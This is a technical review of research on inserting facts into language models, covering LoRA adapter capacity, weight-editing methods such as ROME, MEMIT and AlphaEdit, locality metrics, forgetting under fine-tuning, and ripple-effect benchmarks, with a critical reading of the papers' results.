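One reason is that partial knowledge counts towards stored bits but doesn't produce a right answer. Suppose an answer consists of ten random tokens, or 110 bits. After training, the model gives nine of them a probability of 99% each. It gives the tenth 30%, and gives a wrong token in that position 60%. The answer compresses to 1.9 bits, so the adapter has stored 98% of it. But a model that always writes its most probable token will get the tenth one wrong every time.

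Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found this pattern when they trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to recite texts and phone numbers. The reduction in average loss followed a power law,

$$\Delta L = C\,r^{\alpha}\,\ell^{-\beta} + b$$

where $r$ is the rank, $\ell$ is the length of the text, and the other symbols are fitted constants (this $\alpha$ is not LoRA's scaling constant). The fit was very close, with $R^2$ above 0.98. Low loss did not guarantee recall, however, and in some runs the average loss was near zero while the model got almost no tokens right. A token with a probability above one half is certain to be the most probable one. Failures began at a few tokens that stayed below one half even when the rank went up, and a single position accounted for 28% of first errors on random text.

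Xu and colleagues then changed the training to concentrate on tokens below the threshold. On the phone book with Llama 3.1, one version raised exact recall from 47.0% to 96.1% at rank 32 and from 59.3% to 100% at rank 64. The adapters were the same size, so ordinary training had left much of their capacity unused. Qwen3 had little room to improve because ordinary training already reached 99.5% at rank 32.

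An adapter also stores more of a fact when the training set repeats it. Tan and colleagues put 36 random eight-digit identifiers, of 26.4 bits each, in a training set and trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B for three epochs. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. The identifiers total about 950 bits and the adapter had 2.2 million parameters, so a lack of capacity can't explain the incomplete storage. Reinforcement learning on the same data stored none of the identifiers, because it learns from rewards for the model's own answers and the model never generated a correct identifier by chance.

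### Saturation with phone numbers and CounterFact

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, measured capacity with facts instead of random tokens. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of invented phone-book entries or CounterFact statements. At each rank, recall held steady up to a certain amount of data and then fell sharply. Higher-rank adapters could take more data before this drop, but adapters of low rank, around 4, could learn the most data per parameter to a fixed standard.

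Tan and colleagues found the opposite, and the most likely explanation is training time. Back and colleagues trained every adapter for 1,500 steps of eight examples, or 12,000 examples in total. If a phone-book entry takes somewhat more than 20 tokens, the largest book has under 1,000 entries and each one appeared in training about 12 to 15 times. Each entry in the smallest book appeared more than 200 times.

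A thousand phone numbers contain 33,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 5 million parameters, which could hold about 10 million bits at 2 bits each. The phone numbers would take up well under 1% of that capacity, which suggests that an adapter that fails to learn them has not run out of room.

Some of the apparent extra capacity at high rank could also just be faster learning. Back and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, which cancels the division by $r$ in LoRA's formula, so the first update grows with the rank, much as it would with a higher learning rate.

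In further tests on Llama, adapters on MLP layers alone always beat those on attention layers alone. Adapters on the first 16 layers generally did better than those on the last 16, which saturated sooner. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' choice to fine-tune a late layer in a similar Llama model, though their main concern was general capability.

### Three thousand facts in a rank-1 adapter

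Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, stored far more in a smaller adapter. They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and asked Llama-3.1-8B each one with different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then added a rank-1 adapter with about 1.8 million parameters to the MLP layers and trained it for ten passes on up to 3,000 unknown facts. The model learned 98% of the 3,000, under lenient scoring that accepted the right answer anywhere in the output.

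They also tried adding facts that the model already knew, or paraphrases of the new questions. The last two columns give the rates at which answers moved up or down between "never right", "sometimes right" and "always right" after training on 3,000 facts (all values in %):

| Added for each new fact | Reliability, 500 facts | Reliability, 3,000 facts | Improved | Worsened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
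| Nothing | 100 | 98 | 22.2 | 23.5 |
| One known fact | 99 | 92 | 22.9 | 20.2 |
| Ten known facts | 97 | 48 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| One paraphrase | 99 | 97 | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| Ten paraphrases | 100 | 99 | 21.3 | 25.3 |

Adding ten known facts to the training data for each new fact halved reliability. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to slower learning rather than a lack of space in the adapter. This seems right, since known facts add little that the adapter needs to store. Adding ten paraphrases of each new fact made the training set just as large, but each paraphrase gave the model another exposure to a new fact.

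Known facts reduced the harm to other answers. The "improved" column overstates the gains for every version, because the 3,000 training facts make up 14% of the test questions. Outside the training set, the model probably lost more than it gained in every case.

Training on more facts did not always do more harm. With no extra examples, training on ten facts made 24.5% of answers worse, compared with 14.8% for 50 facts. The unedited model had declined to answer 3,189 times. After training on the ten facts, it never declined, and it answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times. Ten facts fit into one batch, so this damage took only about ten gradient steps at a high learning rate, and a full adapter can't have caused it.

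### The form of the training data

Back and colleagues kept the adapter at rank 16 and varied the training data. They used the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers and had GPT-4.1 score the model's answers to 450 questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Training data for each paper | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
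| 40 questions with answers | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| 8 summaries and 40 questions | 2,995 | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| Text, summaries, rewrites and questions | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Question-and-answer data nearly doubled the score on Llama. Part of the gain must come from practising the test format, and some of the 40 training questions about a short introduction probably also resemble its 30 test questions. Question quality mattered too, as questions written by GPT-4.1 worked better than those written by Llama.

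Training on plain text can fail to teach a model new facts even when every weight is trainable. Rüdiger and Raschka (2026), in *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B on a 300-page German history book and tested it with 102 multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The model scored 27.4% before training, 29.4% after LoRA and 30.4% after full fine-tuning, each with its own tuned settings. A shortage of trainable parameters can't explain the low score after full fine-tuning. Their method, MiCA, scored 39.2%. It fixes LoRA's $B$ matrix to the output directions that the original weights use least and trains only $A$, which halves the number of trained parameters at a given rank. MiCA's lead over full fine-tuning is only nine questions, and the adapters were on attention matrices only, so the ranking could change in a larger test.

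### One large adapter or many small ones

Because low ranks looked efficient, Back and colleagues split a phone book of 64,000 tokens among eight rank-4 adapters. They also trained one rank-32 adapter, with the same total number of parameters, on the whole book. With the right small adapter always switched on during testing, the eight kept high accuracy, while the large one saturated.

The comparison probably favoured the small adapters. According to the listed settings, each adapter in the phone-book tests trained for 1,500 steps, so the large adapter would have been trained on each entry four or five times, and each small one on its own entries more than 30 times.

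A system with several adapters has to choose which one to use for each question. Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each of the machine-learning papers, then used a text-embedding model to choose the adapter whose paper was most similar to the question, as a retrieval system would. This scored lower than a single adapter trained on all the papers. In a separate test, three methods that compare the adapters with the question's tokens were no better overall.

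One hedge is to merge the three most likely adapters. Adding up their weight changes failed badly because it made the total change too large. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before combining the rest, performed roughly as well as the single adapter. However, scores fell with each adapter added to a merge, even when all of them were relevant.

Questions that draw on several parts of a text are harder still. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts, a single adapter on Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.1 for overlap with the reference answers. With one adapter per passage, the score was 20.0 when the system picked one adapter and 22.4 when it merged three. Separate adapters therefore suit facts that people will ask about one at a time, from sources that are easy to tell apart.

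### Whether LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

Two well-known papers seem to disagree on this. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, both on billions of tokens of raw text and on smaller sets of questions with answers. These are the best scores (in %) on HumanEval, a programming test, and on GSM8K:

| Training data | Tokens in the data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
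| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, raw text | 20 billion | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 14.7 billion | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Code, questions and answers | 73 million | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 103 million | 64.2 | 63.4 |

Thinking Machines Lab found in 2025 that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on the instruction and reasoning datasets typical of post-training. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 and compared losses instead of test scores. High-rank adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then learned more slowly, with the slowdown starting later at higher ranks.

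The two papers' results conflict less than their titles do. Both find that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets but can match it on smaller ones, given a high enough rank, a well-chosen learning rate and adapters on the MLP layers.

Capacity explains the two ends of this range. Thinking Machines Lab estimates the loss on typical training text at about one bit per token, which is an upper limit on the storage needed to memorise it. Memorising 20 billion tokens would therefore take up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, enough for 1.3 to 2.2 billion bits, whereas the whole model could hold about 27 billion. The 73 million tokens of code questions would take up to about 73 million bits, well within the adapter's capacity.

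Capacity explains less at intermediate ranks. At rank 64 the adapter has room for at least 320 million bits, over four times what the code questions require, yet it scored 41.7% after four passes. Biderman and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that full fine-tuning on code changes the weights by matrices with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. They add that a low-rank solution could still exist even if training doesn't reach it. Thinking Machines Lab also found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank, and suspects the reason is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Accuracy on the training task is also an incomplete measure, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters with nearly the same accuracy on it could generalise very differently depending on $\alpha$ and the learning rate.

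### When capacity limits fact insertion

Facts contain little information compared with these datasets. If an answer takes 40 bits, the 100,000 ZsRE facts in the largest test by Yang and colleagues come to 4 million bits, about 5% of what a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama should hold. The answers to the half-million questions in WikiBigEdit would take up about a quarter of that capacity. Capacity starts to matter for a rank-1 adapter with more than about 100,000 facts, for low-rank adapters on attention alone, and for adapters that must reproduce tens of millions of tokens word for word.

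Below those sizes, poor recall of the training questions is usually a sign of a problem with the training procedure. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B for 4,000 steps at three learning rates, and it stored 57%, 76% and 86% of the data as the rate rose from 0.0003 to 0.003. The order of training can matter even more, as it did when Yang and colleagues switched to repeated passes for AdaLoRA. More passes and a better learning rate are therefore worth trying before a higher rank, even when the adapter seems full. If the model recalls the training questions but fails on reworded ones, a higher rank is unlikely to help, and the training data needs more wordings of each fact.

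## Measurements of damage to the rest of the model

An edit can change a model a great deal without lowering its locality score, because many common versions of that score compare the edited model's answers with the answers in the dataset instead of the original model's answers.

### What the common locality scores miss

Liu, Xu and colleagues examined three such scores in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). Exact match requires the model to write the dataset's answer word for word. Token match uses teacher forcing and counts how many tokens of the answer the model ranks first. The comparison score, used on CounterFact, only measures whether the old object is still more probable than the new one.

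They applied these scores to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, using 2,000 locality questions from each dataset. GPT-5-nano judged whether the model's own replies agreed with the dataset's answers, and on ZsRE only 33% did. Even on those questions, exact match was 0.5%, because the model worded its answers differently. Token match was 40.6% on those questions and still 37.6% on the other 67%. The earlier words that teacher forcing supplies often make the rest of the answer predictable. On CounterFact, the model passed the comparison test for 81.2% of the facts on which its reply disagreed with the dataset.

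Scores on unrelated questions can rise when a model is edited. After MEMIT inserted 2,000 ZsRE facts in one batch, token match on such questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original one directly. Both models read the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities they give to the next token. One measure is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The other is easier to interpret. If $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens after question $q$, the top-$k$ overlap is

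$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta^*$ the edited ones. If four of the original five most likely tokens are still in the top five, the top-5 overlap is 80%.

One experiment varied MEMIT's preservation weight $\lambda$ from 150 to 1.5 million to see which scores respond to damage. On ZsRE, token match stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, with no consistent trend. Top-1 overlap, the share of unrelated questions on which the most likely first token is unchanged after editing, fell steadily from 82.6% to 29.4% as $\lambda$ decreased. At the usual $\lambda$ of 15,000 it was 43.6%, so editing had changed that token on more than half of the questions.

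The choice of score also changes which method looks safest. Liu and colleagues compared ten methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with 2,000 facts in one batch. The table shows the scores for six of them (in %). PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

| Method | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact comparison score | CounterFact top-1 overlap | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE token match | ZsRE top-1 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
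| Unedited | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 97.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 93.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 71.0 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

On ZsRE, PMET has the second-highest token match of all ten methods and the second-lowest top-1 overlap. AlphaEdit has a higher token match than MEMIT but a lower top-1 overlap, although it is designed to leave existing knowledge unchanged. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to AlphaEdit's null space being only approximate.

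If locality is a real property of a method, the method should rank similarly on both datasets. Kendall's $\tau$ measures this agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.09 between the CounterFact comparison score and ZsRE token match. It was 0.97 when top-1 overlap was used for both datasets, but only 0.73 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 on GPT-2 XL.

Top-1 overlap probably overstates the damage on ZsRE, because it depends only on the first token of the reply. The unedited Llama model almost never replied with the bare answer, so its exact match was 0.2%. This rose to 5.1% after MEMIT and 9.9% after PMET. The edits seem to have taught the model to begin with the answer, which changes the first token even where the model's knowledge is intact. The ten methods do not include fine-tuning or LoRA, so how those would rank is not yet known.

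### Why a small weight change might do large damage

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the damage. They ran 100,000 texts through a model and recorded the output of an MLP layer for each. After subtracting the average output, they used a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the outputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. Along the $k$-th direction, $u_k$, the centered outputs have a typical size of $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the singular value and $n$ is the number of texts.

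An edit changes the layer's output by some vector $\Delta h$, which has the component $c_k = u_k\cdot\Delta h$ along $u_k$. The size of that component relative to the usual signal is

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose an edit shifts the output by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the signal is typically 10 along one and 0.01 along the other. Then $R_k$ is 0.01 for the strong direction and 10 for the weak one. The later layers were trained on ordinary outputs, so they may make errors when the output in some direction is ten times its usual size. ROME's least-squares objective weights all output directions equally, so it doesn't penalize a shift more where the signal is weak.

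The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The outputs vary very unevenly, so that some directions carry almost no signal. Ren and colleagues call this dimensional collapse.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, $\Delta h\approx J\,\Delta W\,x$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the layer's nonlinear function. (For the down-projection matrix no nonlinear function follows, so at the edited layer $\Delta h=\Delta W\,k$ exactly.)
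- The directions $u_k$ stay roughly the same over a short run of edits, so that one can add up the shifts.

If every edit pushes the same way along a weak direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. That is the worst case, because shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel. Ren and colleagues also report that the weak directions drift quickly during sequential editing, which violates the third assumption. They expect this drift to make the damage worse than the formula predicts.

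The measurements support the theory less well than they seem to. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 194 and the smallest 0.0000034, a ratio of 57 million. But the effective rank was 79% of the full 4,096 dimensions, so most directions carry signal. After a single MEMIT edit, the average $R_k$ in this layer was 339 and the maximum was 1.38 million. Dividing the maximum by 4,096 gives 337, so one direction accounts for nearly the whole average, and the other 4,095 average between 1 and 4. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic also can't resolve a ratio as large as 57 million, so that one direction may be little more than rounding error.

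Some of the other figures seem to result from a measurement fault. According to the appendix, single edits by ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each shifted the output of layer 30 by 9.00 on average, and the three methods also agree to two decimal places at layers 10, 15, 20 and 25. The methods compute different weight changes, so this agreement is very unlikely. The results of the test of whether the leading 2,000 directions stay in place are just as odd. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, AlphaEdit scored 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four, but adding an edit shouldn't restore the original directions. Both patterns could be explained if some of the before-and-after comparisons used different texts or settings. That would also cast doubt on the finding that one edit exceeds the normal signal in 99.98% of directions, which is hard to reconcile with a model that still answers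 questions.

Ren and colleagues then checked whether a larger $R_k$ goes with worse results over a sequence of edits. They took the median $R_k$ in each layer, averaged it over the edited layers, and calculated its rank correlation with each measure of edit quality:

| Measure | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.20 |
| Generalisation | −0.86 | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
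| Locality | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.66 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME, mostly strong for MEMIT, and not statistically significant for AlphaEdit. The p-values imply only nine points per correlation, each taken at a different stage of the same sequence. Since both $R_k$ and the damage increase with the number of edits, the edit count alone could produce strong negative correlations. A better test would be to hold the number of edits fixed and check whether the edits with the largest $R_k$ do the most harm. Ren and colleagues describe the framework as a falsifiable hypothesis and say that a large $R_k$ indicates risk, not failure.

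### Edited models under realistic tests

The experiments in the same paper don't depend on the theory. Ren and colleagues inserted facts one after another, let the final model write its answers freely and had Qwen2.5-72B judge them. The judge agreed with people on 96% of 250 sampled cases. They also tested a retrieval baseline called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which leaves the weights alone and adds the relevant new facts to the prompt. After all the ZsRE facts, of which there were more than a thousand, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored as follows (in %):

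| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

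ROME failed after fewer edits than MEMIT. ROME's reliability fell from 73% after 10 edits to 2% after 50. MEMIT's was still 71% after 500 edits but had fallen to 0% by 1,000.

The unedited model's locality is only 14.3%, so AlphaEdit's 8.4% is one of the scores that Liu and colleagues criticise. AlphaEdit kept a little under 60% of the original figure. On a second dataset, WikiData-counterfact, locality fell much further, from 30.2% to 1.3%. Ren and colleagues also compared the edited model's output with the original model's, token by token. After a single AlphaEdit edit, 20.7% of the replies to unrelated questions were identical to the original ones. That share fell to 1.3% after the whole sequence of edits. This check counts harmless rewordings as changes, but a fall of that size suggests that AlphaEdit's side effects accumulate.

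AlphaEdit was also sensitive to its settings. Changing the weight of its size penalty from 10 to 1 lowered reliability after the ZsRE sequence from 66.7% to 37.2%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, its reliability ended at or near zero with either setting.

Facts about events were harder to insert than single triples. For these tests, GPT-4o split each event into triples, which were inserted one by one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit lowered locality from 56.7% to 40.6% when it inserted one event at a time and to 20.0% when it inserted them in sequence. Portability, which measures whether the model can answer questions about the event, was about 14% in both cases, up from 7.1% before editing.

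### Editing a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Ren and colleagues tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, where a model that has lost its general ability has nowhere to hide:

| Method | Average before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
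| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The AlphaEdit row contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that editing weights consistently damages core capabilities. After 100 edits, the model's mathematics score had fallen by less than half a point. Its average on three broader tests fell from 54.2% to 52.9%, mostly because of a drop on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. However, 100 edits is a short sequence, and AlphaEdit's locality on Llama-3.1 kept falling well after that.

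The edits also succeeded less often in this model. With single edits, AlphaEdit reached 43% reliability and ROME 36%. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this can lead it away from the inserted answer. One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model began with "Dagobert?", then wrote that Eteocles was a king of the Franks and settled on Clovis I, which is neither the inserted answer nor the true one. Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax. The model wrote that Hornax must be a Latin name for Hercules and answered "Hercules". In both cases it made up facts that reconciled the edit with what it had already learned.

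### The lead of the retrieval baseline

SCR had the highest reliability in the sequential tests on every model. On Llama-3.1 it scored 84.4%, compared with 69.5% for AlphaEdit, and its lead in portability was far larger. Its drawback is that it answers more slowly.

The retrieval method SCR also lowered locality on WikiData-counterfact, from 29.7% to 11.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 31.9% to 22.2% for Mistral, presumably because irrelevant retrieved facts misled the models. In the token-level check after the full sequence, 46% of SCR's replies to unrelated questions matched the original model's.

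Ren and colleagues also measured damage by giving edited models the same retrieval system as the original. After ten AlphaEdit edits, portability was 43.6%, compared with 47.9% for the unedited model with retrieval. After the full ZsRE sequence, the figures were 26.8% and 46.4%. The AlphaEdit model had the relevant facts in its prompt but used them much less well than the unedited model did. Either its ability to use text in the prompt had declined, or the edited associations interfered. The models that ROME and MEMIT had ruined scored zero even with the facts in their prompts.

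### Whether the verdict covers fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues conclude that the damage is largely independent of the editing algorithm. Their evidence is good for locate-then-edit methods applied in sequence but weak for fine-tuning, because they tested only two fine-tuning baselines, FT-L and AdaLoRA.

FT-L, which uses a faulty loss, reached only 2% to 19% reliability across DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B, even on single edits. AdaLoRA reached 18% to 59% but collapsed when it trained on the facts in sequence. It had also collapsed in other tests until researchers switched to repeated passes. LocFT-BF, which also makes repeated passes, inserted 3,000 facts into a Llama 3 model with almost no loss of general capability.

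That result is also a problem for the theory. The formula for $R_k$ doesn't depend on how a method computed its weight change, so if small shifts along weak directions were enough to ruin a model, LocFT-BF should have ruined Llama 3 too. Perhaps repeated passes and mini-batches produce changes that mostly avoid those directions, or perhaps the directions matter less than Ren and colleagues think. Measuring $R_k$ during a LocFT-BF run would help decide between these explanations and would take few resources. Ren and colleagues accept that weight editing may still work under carefully constrained conditions.

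### Forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Many people choose LoRA because they expect it to forget less than full fine-tuning. The best-known evidence is from Biderman and colleagues, who found in 2024 that Llama-2-7B kept more of its ability outside the training subject when trained on code or mathematics with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But LoRA also learned less on the large datasets, and a model that learns less is likely to forget less.

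Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, compared the two methods at the same amount of learning. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice questions from four tests and trained it only on the questions it got wrong. They then counted how many of those questions it got right after training, and how many it had got right before but now got wrong.

| Test | Learned, full fine-tuning | Forgotten, full fine-tuning | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, LoRA |
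| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 168 | 188 | 168 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 264 | 193 | 286 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 104 | 88 | 104 | 79 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 86 | 163 | 86 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 703 | 551 | 705 |

The totals are almost identical. But the experiment tested only one small model and one adapter, which had rank 16 and was applied only to the attention layers. It also used plain gradient descent, which makes the model forget unusually many old answers for each new one it learns. When Yang and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with Adam, the model learned 1,937 questions and forgot 695, which is more than three times as many learned as before and about the same number forgotten. LoRA might not match full fine-tuning under Adam.

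Training only on mistakes probably also inflates the forgetting. When Yang and colleagues trained on the mistakes from all four tests together, full fine-tuning taught the model 94.9% of them but made it fail 91.7% of the questions it used to get right. A model that had simply lost the knowledge would still get about 20% to 25% of those questions right by guessing, but this one got only 8.3%. It seems to have learned to avoid whichever option it would have picked before, which works well on a training set made up entirely of its own errors. LoRA and full fine-tuning can both learn to do this, and if they did, their equal totals are weak evidence about ordinary facts.

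Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, found a difference in LoRA's favour. They trained a separate adapter on Qwen3-8B for each document, including patient records, research papers, stories, earnings reports and technical notes. Each adapter was trained on generated questions about its document to match the full set of token probabilities that the same model produced with the document in its prompt, rather than a fixed answer. They checked for forgetting with tests of arithmetic, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

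They report catastrophic forgetting for full fine-tuning, for large MLP adapters (small extra networks inserted in each layer) and for Cartridges, but not for LoRA. A Cartridge is a trained block of stored attention states placed before the prompt. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but scores still fell by 6% on these tests and 13% on programming. Evidently, a method can cause forgetting without changing the weights if the part it adds stays active for every question.

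Full fine-tuning also did worse at the main task, averaging 59.8 over the five sets of questions, while LoRA at rank 64 averaged 64.5 with the right document's adapter switched on. Full fine-tuning was weakest where the scoring penalized badly formed answers, as with the formulas required for the earnings reports. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues connect this with forgetting, since a model that no longer follows formatting instructions can lose marks on facts it has learned.

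These results are compatible because the adapters had different things to learn. Biderman and colleagues trained on new subjects at a scale where LoRA sometimes learned less than full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues stopped training when the methods had learned the same amount, and used targets that directly opposed the model's existing choices. In the one-document experiments, each adapter had only some thousands of tokens to store, and the model itself generated the targets, so learning them required little change in how it writes or follows instructions. An adapter may therefore cause very little forgetting when it learns a small amount from targets close to the model's own output, but LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting in general.

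Forgetting also depends on the structure of the weight changes, so two adapters can learn a new task equally well but forget different amounts. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds new singular vectors to a weight matrix, which they called intruder dimensions. These have large singular values and are nearly orthogonal to the existing singular vectors. Full fine-tuning mostly doesn't add them. Shrinking the intruder dimensions after training reduced forgetting with little loss of accuracy on the new task, so much of LoRA's forgetting seems to come from a few directions in each matrix.

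Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU give a model no chance to decline, so they would miss the damage Pletenev and colleagues saw when their model stopped declining questions altogether. An evaluation of side effects should therefore include questions that the original model declined to answer, and count how many now get a made-up answer.

### Updating only the weights that agree

Yang and colleagues explain forgetting with the same kind of calculation that shows how one gradient step spreads to other prompts. Let $g_I$ be the gradient of the loss on the new questions and $g_M$ the gradient on the questions the model already answers correctly. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ on the new questions changes the loss on the old ones by about

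$$\Delta L_M \approx -\eta\; g_M\cdot g_I$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the model gets worse at the old questions. The model mainly forgot the questions for which the formula predicts this. On MMLU, among the old questions with a negative dot product, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the third whose gradients were most strongly opposed and 1.4% of the third whose gradients were least opposed.

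The dot product is a sum with one term per weight. Across the models and tests, roughly 25% to 50% of the weights contributed positive terms, so changing those weights reduced the loss on the old questions as well as the new ones. At each step, Collaborative Parameter Learning updates only these weights and freezes the rest, so the loss on the old questions can't rise if the step is small enough.

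With access to all the old questions, the method learned at least as many new ones as ordinary fine-tuning in every test and forgot none. That zero is a score on the same questions that decided which weights to freeze, so it says little about the rest of what the model knows. A fairer test used about half of the old questions to choose the weights and the other half to measure forgetting:

| Test | Forgotten, ordinary fine-tuning | Forgotten, mixing in old questions | Forgotten, agreeing weights only |
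| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 110 | 61 | 46 |
| MedQA | 143 | 58 | 33 |
| ARC-C | 49 | 14 | 9 |
| CSQA | 94 | 28 | 18 |

The method cut forgetting by more than half on unseen questions and learned more new answers than mixing did. With reworded prompts, the model forgot 98 MMLU questions, compared with 263 after ordinary fine-tuning. Because the method both froze weights and kept only helpful directions, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weight change's direction from the effect of its size. But only making the change smaller would normally reduce learning, and this method learned as much or more.

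The protection still covers only what the old questions represent. Yang and colleagues drew old and new questions from the same four tests, so half of the known material represents the other half well. Someone inserting facts about photographers' marriages would have to choose which of the model's millions of other facts to include in the protected set.

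## Tests of whether the model reasons with the inserted fact

An edit should also change the answers that follow from the new fact, such as the birth year of Grete Stern's husband. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata and 2,000 invented facts, half of which are about popular subjects.

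### The consequences of one edit

Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits then tests six things:

- Logic: Carminowe's sibling is now Prince, because the relation is symmetric.
- A step after the edit: the profession of Prince's sibling can now be Carminowe's profession.
- A step before the edit: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now has Carminowe as a sibling.
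- Aliases: "Prince Roger Nelson" has the same new sibling.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling too.
- Other relations: Prince's mother is the same as before.

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model had given correctly beforehand. A low score therefore doesn't come from a failed insertion. On GPT-2 XL, the averages over the three groups of facts (in %) were:

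| Question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| A step after the edit | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| A step before the edit | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other relations | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row measures damage from the edit rather than reasoning with the inserted fact. The model had answered all of these questions correctly, but after an edit to the same subject it got more than 60% of them wrong. Accuracy on aliases was higher, at least 86.8% in every setting.

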